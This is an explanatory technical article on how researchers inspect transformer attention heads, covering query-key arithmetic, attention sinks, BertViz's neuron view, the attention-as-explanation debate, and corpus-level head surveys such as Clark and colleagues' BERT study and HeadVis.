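# Visualising attention heads across a corpus: neuron views, annotated search, and joint maps of queries and keys

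## What an attention head computes and what there is to see

An attention head is the part of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, that carries information from one position in a text to another. Such a model contains hundreds or thousands of heads. Training determines what each head does, so researchers have to work out its role afterwards by inspection. Since 2017 they have built interactive tools for this. The early ones drew a head's behaviour on one sentence, and the later ones collect it from thousands of passages. Reading these displays takes some familiarity with the arithmetic of a head, which is fairly short.

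A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers interact only through it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which is made up of neurons and handles each token separately. Only the attention heads let one token's vector affect another's.

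### Queries, keys and values

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what would count as a match for the token, the key encodes what queries can match in that token, and the value is what the head passes on if there is a match. Much of the early work on heads used Google's BERT-base and OpenAI's GPT-2 small, where each of these vectors has 64 components.

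Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and with it the rule for comparing queries with keys:

attention weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here q is the query of one token, k runs over the keys of all the tokens it may attend to, and d is the number of components in each vector. The dot product q·k multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. Dividing this by √d gives the attention score. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one.

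Take d = 4, a query q = (1, 1, 2, 0) and three keys.

| Key | Dot product with q | Score (divided by √4 = 2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| k₂ = (0, 0, 1, 5) | 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| k₃ = (1, −1, 0, 3) | 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The head now adds up 0.67 of the first token's value vector, 0.24 of the second's and 0.09 of the third's. A fourth learned matrix maps this sum back to full width, and the head adds the result to the residual stream of the token that supplied the query. Although k₂ is the longest of the three keys, its length doesn't raise its score, because its large component is multiplied by a zero in the query.

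The division by √d is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to give larger dot products. They suspected that large values push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training become extremely small. Even in the small example, leaving out the division would raise the first weight from 0.67 to 0.87.

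The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. The weights also sum to one whatever the scores are. Even a query of all zeros, which matches no key, gives each of the three tokens a weight of one third.

Which keys take part depends on the model. BERT is bidirectional, so every token attends to the whole text. GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, and a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models of this kind use a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. If k₃ belonged to a later token, GPT-2 would split the weight between the other two keys, 0.73 to 0.27. Some behaviours can therefore exist in one model but not the other. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found five BERT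 heads that on average put more than half of their attention on the next token. GPT-2 cannot contain such a head. Most current language models have the same restriction as GPT-2.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices of a head work in two pairs. The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines the attention weights and so where the head attends. The value and output matrices also act only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. As a thought experiment, they suggest running a model twice, recording all the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. What a head writes is then a linear function of the vectors it reads.

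A picture of attention weights therefore shows about half of what a head computes. Two heads with identical attention weights may copy different information, and a head that gives a token a weight of 0.9 copies almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero.

### Null attention

That last case is very common. In many heads, most of the attention falls on a token with no evident bearing on the text. In GPT-2 this is typically the first token, and in BERT it is typically the separator, a special token that marks the end of each stretch of input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, point out that the phenomenon has several names. It is called "null attention" in Vig and Belinkov (2019), *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, "no-op" in Clark and colleagues, and "attention sink" in most recent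 work. Barbero and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, form strong sinks.

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. One head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, and from words other than nouns it attends mostly to the separator. They also measured how sensitive BERT's prediction error was to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, attending more or less to the separator had little effect on the error, as one would expect if that attention does nothing.

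The current explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute cannot lower them all at once and has to put them where they have little effect. Suppose the three tokens above were preceded by another token that scored 5 with every query and had a value vector near zero. For a query that scores 0 with the other three, this first token would get 98 percent of the weight, and the head would write almost nothing. A key that scored 10 could still get more than 99 percent. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B, a Google model, that works much like this. The head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the passage.

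*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one particular task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. If it put substantial weight on other tokens at those positions, its value matrix would have to shrink them to almost nothing to output zero, and the model could not then output their average at the trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the same task without a sink. The task is artificial, and for deeper models the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position.

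Trained language models provide supporting evidence. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), adding to the softmax a phantom entry that absorbs weight but belongs to no token cut the attention on the first position to 0.5 percent. The evidence on gates, which let a head scale down its own output, is less clear. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) presents gating as removing the reason for a sink, but the models in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that had only a gate still had sinks.

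*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how GPT-2 small produces its sink. Each head adds a constant vector, the query bias, to all its queries. The key at the first position aligns with that constant, so it scores highly with every query regardless of content. In layers 4 to 11, the first position receives about 56 percent of the attention from tokens in the second half of the text. Blanking out the first token's embedding left this figure unchanged, while giving the first position the position code of the second cut it to under 2 percent. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position rather than on the token there. Models without query biases also have sinks, so other architectures must produce them differently.

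A sink may not always mean that a head is idle. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the model as a whole by limiting how much the tokens' vectors blend together over many layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes a rival interpretation, in which the sink holds information that the model collects later. Clark and colleagues considered a similar idea for BERT but doubted it, because the separators attend almost entirely to themselves and each other and so gather little from the text. Still, heavy attention to the first token seems to be a strong hint that a head is doing nothing, and checking the value vectors can confirm this.

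### Why heads are harder to display than neurons

A feed-forward neuron produces one number per token, and a list of the passages where that number is highest gives a reasonable first idea of what the neuron does. This method is harder to apply to attention heads because, as Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *HeadVis*, a head produces a weight for every pair of tokens. On a passage of 128 tokens, a BERT head produces 16,384 weights, compared with 128 numbers for a neuron. BERT-base has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), so it produces about 2.4 million weights for the same passage.

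A head's matching rule is also more complicated than a neuron's. A neuron responds to a single direction in the residual stream, while a head's score in BERT or GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products, each with a query side and a key side, and two tokens can match through any mixture of them. A head also has two circuits. The QK circuit determines where it attends and the OV circuit determines what it copies, so explaining the first does not explain the second. Writing the circuits out in full does not help much, because the results are so large. Elhage and colleagues expanded the OV circuit of a one-layer model into a table from every vocabulary entry to every other, and with a vocabulary of around 50,000, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries.

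### From one prompt to a distribution

A head's function across a data distribution is what it does on text in general, with each kind of text counted as often as it occurs, rather than on a sentence somebody chose. Researchers estimate it from a sample by running many passages through the model and recording where each query's attention went, and sometimes the head's output. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) contains such a count for the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 102,400 queries. Excluding sinks, 8.1 percent of the attention went to the previous token and 17.3 percent to function tokens at least 65 tokens back. These averages hide considerable variation between heads, a third of which accounted for half of the non-sink attention.

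One prompt cannot reveal such a function, partly because the head may be dormant on it. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues (2024) of a head in Llama 2-7B whose attention patterns vary on computer code but concentrate on the first token on Wikipedia text. A researcher who tested the head only on an encyclopaedia article would dismiss it as inactive. Induction heads are also easy to miss. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and helps predict that B comes next, but many passages contain few such repeats. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that three dormant induction heads in GPT-2 put between 79 and 97 percent of their attention on the first token over corpus text.

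Even when a head is active on the prompt, its attention pattern usually fits several rules. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, use the example sentence "The brown capybara is sleeping now". A head that attends from "capybara" to "brown" may be linking nouns to their adjectives, or it may always attend to the previous token. Clark and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in BERT. Their best head for linking a noun to the noun it modifies was right 70.4 percent of the time, but picking the next word was right 70.2 percent of the time. For linking direct objects to their verbs, the best head scored 86.8 percent against 40.0 for a positional baseline, which gives the grammatical description some support. Distinguishing a grammatical rule from a positional one takes many sentences. Even then, a sample can miss what a head does, since a corpus without code would also make the Llama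 head look idle.

The main tools appeared over about nine years and show different things. In 2017 Llion Jones built a viewer for Tensor2Tensor, a Google software library, that showed where the heads of one layer attend on a given input. BertViz, which Vig (2019) presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, added an overview of all heads and a view of which query and key components produce an attention weight. In 2019–20, exBERT let users search an annotated corpus for passages similar to the one they were viewing. AttentionViz, in 2023, showed how a head's queries and keys lie relative to one another over many inputs, though Yeh and colleagues left the value vectors for later work. HeadVis, from 2026, is for studying what a single head does over the full distribution, including both its QK and OV circuits.

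## Reading one head on one input, down to single neurons

BertViz displays a transformer's attention on a text the user supplies. It runs inside a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output, and a few lines of Python load a model, run it on a sentence and draw the result. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* describes its three views, which work at different scales. A user would typically find a promising head in the model view, examine it in the head view, and then open the neuron view to see how its attention weights arise.

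### From every head to one head

The model view is a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, both numbered from zero. Each thumbnail shows lines from the attending tokens on the left to the attended tokens on the right but omits the words, so only the shape of the pattern is visible. Horizontal stripes mean that tokens attend to themselves, and a triangle means that they all attend to the first token. In GPT-2's deeper layers, Vig and Belinkov found thumbnails with a few sharp lines, which suggest a head that links particular pairs of tokens.

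BERT can take two sentences at once, and heads that connect them appear as a cross-hatch when visualised. Vig gave it "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug", and identified layer 3, head 0 by this pattern. Researchers studying how a model detects paraphrases could start with these heads, since they may show which words it matches between two texts.

Triangles are very common in GPT-2. In Vig and Belinkov's Wikipedia sample, an average of 57 percent of the model's attention went to the first token, and for some heads the figure was over 97 percent. An earlier paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), suggested giving the model a dedicated null position, which would at least separate idle attention from real attention to the first word. The phantom softmax entry in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* is a later version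 of much the same idea.

Clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the words. The head view, which closely follows Jones's 2017 viewer, gives the user more control. It prints the text in two columns and joins them with lines, which are coloured by head and are thicker where the attention weight is larger. The user chooses a layer and one or more of its heads. Selecting a token hides the lines from all the others, and for BERT a filter can also limit the display to, for example, attention from the first sentence to the second. Using this view, Vig found GPT-2 heads that link the items of a list, the verbs of a sentence or the parts of an acronym, and saw similar patterns from the same heads on other inputs.

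One GPT-2 head seemed to link pronouns to the people they referred to. Vig gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". GPT-2's continuation implied that the nurse was speaking after "She" and that the doctor was speaking after "He" ("asked her if she ever had a heart attack"). In the head view, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor".

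Vig presents this as a possible source of gender bias that developers could try to control. The example is suggestive, but it uses only one sentence frame and doesn't establish that this head caused either continuation. In 2020, Vig and other colleagues studied gender bias again, using a causal method. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count that study among the first to use activation patching on neural networks. Activation patching involves copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes.

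### The neuron view, column by column

In the neuron view, a "neuron" is one of the 64 components of a query or key vector, not a neuron of the feed-forward network.

When the user selects a token, the view lays out the calculation of its attention weights from left to right. The query column shows the token's query as a strip of coloured cells, blue for positive values and orange for negative ones, with stronger colour for larger magnitudes. The key column shows the key of every token that can receive attention in the same way. The next column shows the element-wise product of the query and each key, which gives the 64 terms of the dot product separately. The last two columns show the dot product and the attention weight, which is computed by dividing the dot product by √64 = 8 and applying the softmax.

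For the small example in the previous section, with q = (1, 1, 2, 0) and a divisor of 2, the columns would contain the following.

| Key | Key vector | Element-wise product with q | Dot product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 0.67 |
| k₂ | (0, 0, 1, 5) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| k₃ | (1, −1, 0, 3) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |

The product column contains information that the dot product loses. The third key scores zero because a match on the first component cancels a mismatch on the second, but a key of all zeros would also score zero, with nothing to cancel.

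To find the neurons behind a pattern, a reader has to compare cells down this column, from one key to the next. The strongest cell in a row can be misleading because the softmax responds only to differences between scores. The third component makes the largest contribution to the scores of both k₁ and k₂, but it contributes 2 to each, so the head's preference for k₁ over k₂ comes entirely from the first two components.

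The neuron view works with fewer models than the model and head views. According to the *BertViz* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the neuron view supports only the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa included with the tool, because the standard library code doesn't return queries and keys. The other two views need only the attention weights, so they work with most transformers, although long texts and large models slow them down.

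### What the neuron view revealed

In layer 1, head 10 of GPT-2, attention fades steadily with distance from the selected token. Vig had already shown this head in the head view, on "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", and described its attention there as roughly even over the earlier words. The gradual decline is apparently hard to judge from line thickness.

Two features in the neuron view suggest how the pattern arises. First, all the tokens except the first had very similar queries, from which Vig concluded that the head largely ignores the content of the text. But similar queries mean only that the attending word makes little difference, since the keys could still vary with content. Second, in a few neuron positions, the element-wise product of query and key fell as the distance between tokens grew. Because the queries were nearly constant, that trend must come from the keys.

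This pattern would arise if keys scored higher the later they stood in the text. Each token would then attend most to the tokens just before it, because GPT-2's mask removes everything after it. If the score rises by 0.1 per position, each step back multiplies the weight by e^−0.1, or about 0.90. In BERT, which has no such mask, the same keys would direct every token's attention to the end of the text. Vig proposed altering the relevant neurons to control the rate of decay, perhaps with a longer window for scientific text than for a children's story, but did not test this.

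Vig and Belinkov applied the view to layer 8, head 6 of GPT-2, which links items in lists. A few neurons raised the scores of other list items, and a separate one helped direct attention to the first token. Null attention and the list pattern therefore seem to come from different neurons in this head.

In the blog post *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, Vig found that some of BERT's heads use their neurons in quite different ways. In layer 0, head 0, tokens attend fairly evenly to all the words in their own sentence, and two to four neurons dominate the calculation. When the query and key belong to the same sentence, their values at these neurons tend to have the same sign, so the product is positive. When they belong to different sentences, the signs are opposite and the product is strongly negative. This sentence information comes from BERT's input, where each token receives one of two learned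 vectors that mark its sentence. A head in layer 7 that attends to the separator token also relies on a small, fixed set of neurons.

In layer 2, head 0, nearly all the attention goes to the next word. Most of the neurons contribute to the score of that word's key, and the most active ones change with the position in the text. Vig attributes the difference to the number of cases each head has to distinguish. A difference of sign is enough to tell two sentences apart, but BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, so each query here has to match one key out of as many as 512. The learned position vectors that BERT adds to its input make this possible.

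A rough calculation supports the explanation. Two components could in principle be enough to pick out the next word if the 512 keys were spaced evenly around a circle, but neighbouring keys would then be only 0.7 degrees apart. To give the next word a score 5 points above its neighbour's, the product of the query and key lengths would have to be about 530,000. If neighbouring keys were at right angles, a product of 40 would be enough. More dimensions therefore allow positions to be separated with much shorter queries and keys.

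### Contributions depend on the coordinate system

The claim that particular neurons produce a pattern has a mathematical weakness. In the worked example, the first two components of k₃ contribute 1 and −1. Rotating the first two coordinates of the query and of every key by 45 degrees changes the query's (1, 1) to (0, √2) and the third key's (1, −1) to (√2, 0), so both contributions become 0.

| Key | Products before rotation | Products after rotation | Dot product |
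|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | (1, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| k₂ | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| k₃ | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The scores and weights haven't changed, but the neuron view would look different. The match and mismatch in k₃ are gone, and one neuron now accounts for the preference for k₁ over k₂, where two did before.

Both versions describe the same head, because rotating the query and key matrices together leaves the head's scores, and therefore its output, unchanged on every input. Rotations are one of many transformations of queries and keys that preserve the scores, which matters again for joint maps. Feed-forward neurons are more robust in this respect, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the layer's output.

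This objection weakens some findings more than others. For a single query, one can always choose axes so that one component carries the entire score, so the number of active neurons for one pair of tokens is weak evidence. If the same few neurons account for a head's scores on all pairs, as in the same-sentence head, then the pattern needs only a few dimensions, whatever the axes. But a head that uses many neurons doesn't necessarily need many dimensions. The next-word head uses many neurons in BERT's own coordinates but might need fewer in others, so the argument about telling 512 positions apart is better evidence than the neuron count. The finding that the distance-decay head has nearly identical queries holds under any rotation.

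### An attention weight is not an effect

People often take a large attention weight on a token as a sign that the token mattered to the model's prediction. Researchers were already arguing about this when BertViz appeared. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea mainly on BiLSTMs with a single layer of attention on top. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

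They measured importance with gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and with leave-one-out tests, which show how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation of attention with gradients was about 0.37, and with leave-one-out about 0.30, where 1 would mean the same ranking. On posts about hockey and baseball, both were around 0.1. The correlations were much higher in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, at about 0.65 for gradients on film reviews. The low correlations may therefore arise because a BiLSTM has already mixed the words together by the time it attends to them.

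Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review the model attended to "waste", but they found a very different set of weights, centred on "was", that gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. The evidence was in a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

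Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments on alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and searched for substitutes separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many combinations of weights can unsurprisingly give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

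Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, again on BiLSTMs:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly affected performance, so these could not reveal much about attention either way.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points, to find out how much attention varies anyway. It varied little for short film-review sentences and a lot for patients without diabetes.
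- They gave the learned weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.75 with these weights and 0.40 with equal ones.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was possible on all four of the remaining datasets, though usually with less extreme differences than Jain and Wallace had found. On three of the four, the resulting weights were much less useful to the simple model.

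The learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter, but a model can often make the same predictions with other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should make people cautious about looking to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer.

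Neither study used a transformer, and transformers give further reasons for caution. With many layers, the vector at the position of "nurse" soon contains information from other words too, so attention to that position is no longer just attention to the word. The views in BertViz also leave out the value vectors.

To account for the value vectors, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the vector that each attended token adds to the head's output. This vector is the token's value vector, transformed by the output matrix and multiplied by the attention weight. Suppose the transformed value vectors in the worked example have lengths 0.5, 2 and 4. The weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 then give contributions of 0.33, 0.49 and 0.36, so the token with the largest weight contributes least.

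Applying the output matrix first matters because the length of a raw value vector is partly arbitrary. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix would double that length without changing what the head does or the length measured after the output matrix.

Using the Wikipedia data of Clark and colleagues, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator token in BERT contributes little despite its large attention weights. The more weight it received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that attention to the separator does nothing, and counts against a suggestion in *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* that heads attending to it pass sentence-level information to individual words. The neuron view could not have settled this because it shows only how the weights arise.

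Common words also had shorter vectors, although BERT did not attend to them less. In a German–English translation model, vector lengths identified which words translate each other better than attention weights did, with an error rate of 25.0 percent against 29.8 in the best layer. But the lengths measure only what a head adds to the residual stream. Two large contributions can cancel each other out, and later layers may not use the result.

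### Where the dispute stands

The theoretical question remains open, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive support for either side. Looking back on the dispute, in which Wiegreffe had taken part, Saphra and Wiegreffe traced much of it to disagreement over whether an explanation must be faithful by definition.

There is more agreement about how to use attention displays in practice. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using them to generate hypotheses and using interventions, such as switching a head off, to test them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw attention unreliable as a causal explanation but notes that people still use it widely for debugging. The documentation on PyPI now carries a similar warning and suggests other tools for users who want to know how the input affects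 a prediction.

Recent experiments support this. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a number theory problem, whose input positions correspond to whole numbers. Attention correctly indicated that prime positions matter, but it was a poor guide to which ones. Activation patching had its largest effect at position 31, which received almost no attention in the head examined. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. Patching had its second-largest effect at 13, but 11 was not in the top ten.

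In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. This raised the attention on these tokens by 16 to 24 percent, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model. Predictions showed signs of getting worse in a larger Llama model, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without driving it. Their evidence is limited because they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Changing all heads uniformly is also a weak test of whether any particular head's attention matters.

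Other researchers have used attention weights in more elaborate methods. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one that multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, keeping only positive gradients, so a large weight counts for little if changing it would barely affect the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names relevance propagation and attention rollout as standard methods for transformers. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, conserving the total at each step. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for what a token retains of its own vector, and multiplies the results across layers. Rollout traces information through the whole model, but it uses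 only the weights, so it assigns influence to an attention sink even where the sink's value vector is close to zero.

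## Surveying heads over a corpus

BertViz shows what a head does on a sentence the user supplies, but for most heads, nobody knows in advance which sentence would bring out their behaviour. Researchers can instead run a large sample of text through the model, summarise each head's behaviour in a few numbers, and use these to choose which heads and passages to examine.

### An early survey of BERT

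In 2019, Clark and colleagues surveyed BERT-base with the Wikipedia sample described earlier, in segments of up to 128 tokens. Most heads put little attention on the current token, and four put more than half of theirs on the previous one. Heads in early layers often attended to the token that opens BERT's input, those in middle layers to the separator, and those in deep layers to full stops and commas.

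They also measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy. For a set of weights w, this is −Σ w ln w, which is zero when all the attention goes to one token and ln n when n tokens share it equally. Some heads, mainly in the lower layers, typically gave no single word more than 10 percent of their attention, so their output is roughly an average over the sentence. In the last layer, attention from the opening token had an entropy of 3.89, the same as an even spread over 49 tokens. This broad attention makes sense because BERT's training uses the token's final vector to predict whether the second paragraph really follows the first.

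These averages don't measure whether heads track grammar, so Clark and colleagues tested the heads on Wall Street Journal articles annotated to link each word to the word it depends on, such as "the" to its noun. BERT splits about 8 percent of the words into several tokens. To get weights between whole words, they summed the attention to a word's tokens and averaged the attention from them. For each word, they took the word that received the most attention from it as the head's prediction and counted how often this matched the annotation. For comparison, they found the best rule of the form "always choose the word n places away".

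| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | the → cat | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | was → eaten | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive to noun | 's → hat | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | on → mat | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective to noun | red → hat | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Subject to verb | cat → sat | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

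The determiner and preposition heads beat the fixed rules by more than 40 points, which is hard to explain by position alone. The adjective result is weaker evidence. Clark and colleagues tested 144 heads in two directions, from dependent to governing word and the reverse, and the best of these 288 candidates may beat a simple rule by a few points without having much to do with adjectives. Scores also depend on the labels. For possessives, the best head attends from "'s", whereas the annotation links the noun before it, and the head scores 80.5 percent only because "'s" is counted as correct. Under a stricter count it would score poorly, even though it seems to track possession well.

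They ran a similar test for coreference, the linking of expressions that refer to the same person or thing. One head picked out a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69 percent for a rule-based system.

No single head was good at grammar in general. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on the attention weights of all the heads, together with word vectors, and it identified the governing word 77 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent for a parser that had only the word vectors and the distances between words, and 30 percent for one that used a BERT with mostly random weights. Much of BERT's grammatical information is therefore spread over many heads, and a survey that scores heads one at a time will underestimate it.

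### Plotting heads by their similarity

Clark and colleagues also drew a map of the heads, in which each head is a point and heads with similar attention lie close together. To compare two heads on one token, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention distributions P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' attention distributions at a token is zero if the heads attend identically and ln 2, about 0.69, if they attend to entirely different tokens. Summing it over all tokens in the data gives a distance for each of the 10,296 pairs of heads. Multidimensional scaling then places each head as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match the summed distances as closely as possible.

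The map showed several clear clusters, many of which corresponded to behaviours such as attending to the next token. Heads in the same layer also tended to lie close together. Clark and colleagues found this a little surprising, because earlier work had improved a translation model by encouraging its heads to differ. They suggested that this redundancy among heads might come from attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero at random during training.

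Null attention may account for part of the clustering. Suppose two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the separator and the remaining 0.1 on different words. The divergence between them is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, a tenth of the maximum, even though they overlap only in their null attention. In BERT's middle layers, where the separator gets over half of the attention, heads with unrelated functions could easily end up as neighbours.

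Newer evidence that heads in a layer resemble each other comes from their vectors. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to reconstruct a head's queries, keys and values as linear combinations of those of other heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, five other heads explained an average of 76 percent of the variance in a head's keys on web text. The best predictors usually came from the same layer. Training produces this structure. One head's keys explained less than 5 percent of the variance in another's before training, and about half afterwards.

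Two heads with predictable keys can still attend to different tokens, because attention scores also depend on the queries and a linear map can stretch the keys in ways that change the scores. The heads may also copy different information. In OLMo 2, a model with publicly available intermediate training checkpoints, the key matrices of heads in the same layer increasingly overlapped during training, while the value matrices stayed almost separate.

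### The metrics in HeadVis

HeadVis makes this kind of survey interactive. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released it in May 2026, with case studies of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. A script scans a dataset and reduces each head's attention weights to a set of metrics. The tool then plots each head as a point, and the user chooses which metrics to use for the axes and colour. Luger and colleagues recommend starting with heads at the extremes, because these often do something interpretable. The axes have a definite meaning, unlike those of Clark and colleagues' map, but two heads at the same point may have little in common beyond their values on those two metrics.

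The main metrics are simple averages, where w(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. The induction score below uses Luger and colleagues' definition, and the others are in their usual form.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Previous-token score | mean of w(i, i − 1) over all i |
| Self-attention | mean of w(i, i) over all i |
| Entropy | mean over all i of −Σⱼ w(i, j) ln w(i, j) |
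| Induction score | mean of w(i, j) over all pairs where token j − 1 is an earlier copy of token i |

As an example, take the text "the cat saw the cat" and a left-to-right model. Each row of the table contains one query's weights.

| Query | the | cat | saw | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | | | | |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | | | |
| saw | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| the | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
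| cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two pairs count towards the induction score. "Cat" followed the first "the", so the second "the"'s weight on the first "cat" counts (0.7). "Saw" followed the first "cat", so the second "cat"'s weight on "saw" counts (0.5). The induction score is the average of the two, 0.6. Over the last four queries, the previous-token score is 0.3 and the average entropy is 0.82. Most of the previous-token score comes from the first "cat", whose previous token is also the first in the text, so this could be null attention instead. In a long passage, one such weight would hardly affect the average.

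Researchers had already used a version of the induction score on random tokens repeated twice. HeadVis applies it to ordinary text, so the score measures how much induction a head does on the data of interest. A few other metrics use the attention scores before the softmax.

### From a metric to passages

To show the user how a chosen head behaves, the script ranks the passages by the largest attention weight the head produces in each, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles), and saves a sample from every group. In the files that Luger and colleagues specify, decile 10 contains the passages with the highest maxima and decile 1 those with the lowest. A user can compare a head's most striking examples with its typical ones and with passages where it does very little.

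The maximum excludes the first token, both as a query and as a key. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so including it as a query would give every passage a maximum of 1. As a key, the first token often receives null attention. In the example above, excluding the first row and column lowers the maximum from 1.0 to 0.7, which comes from an actual instance of induction.

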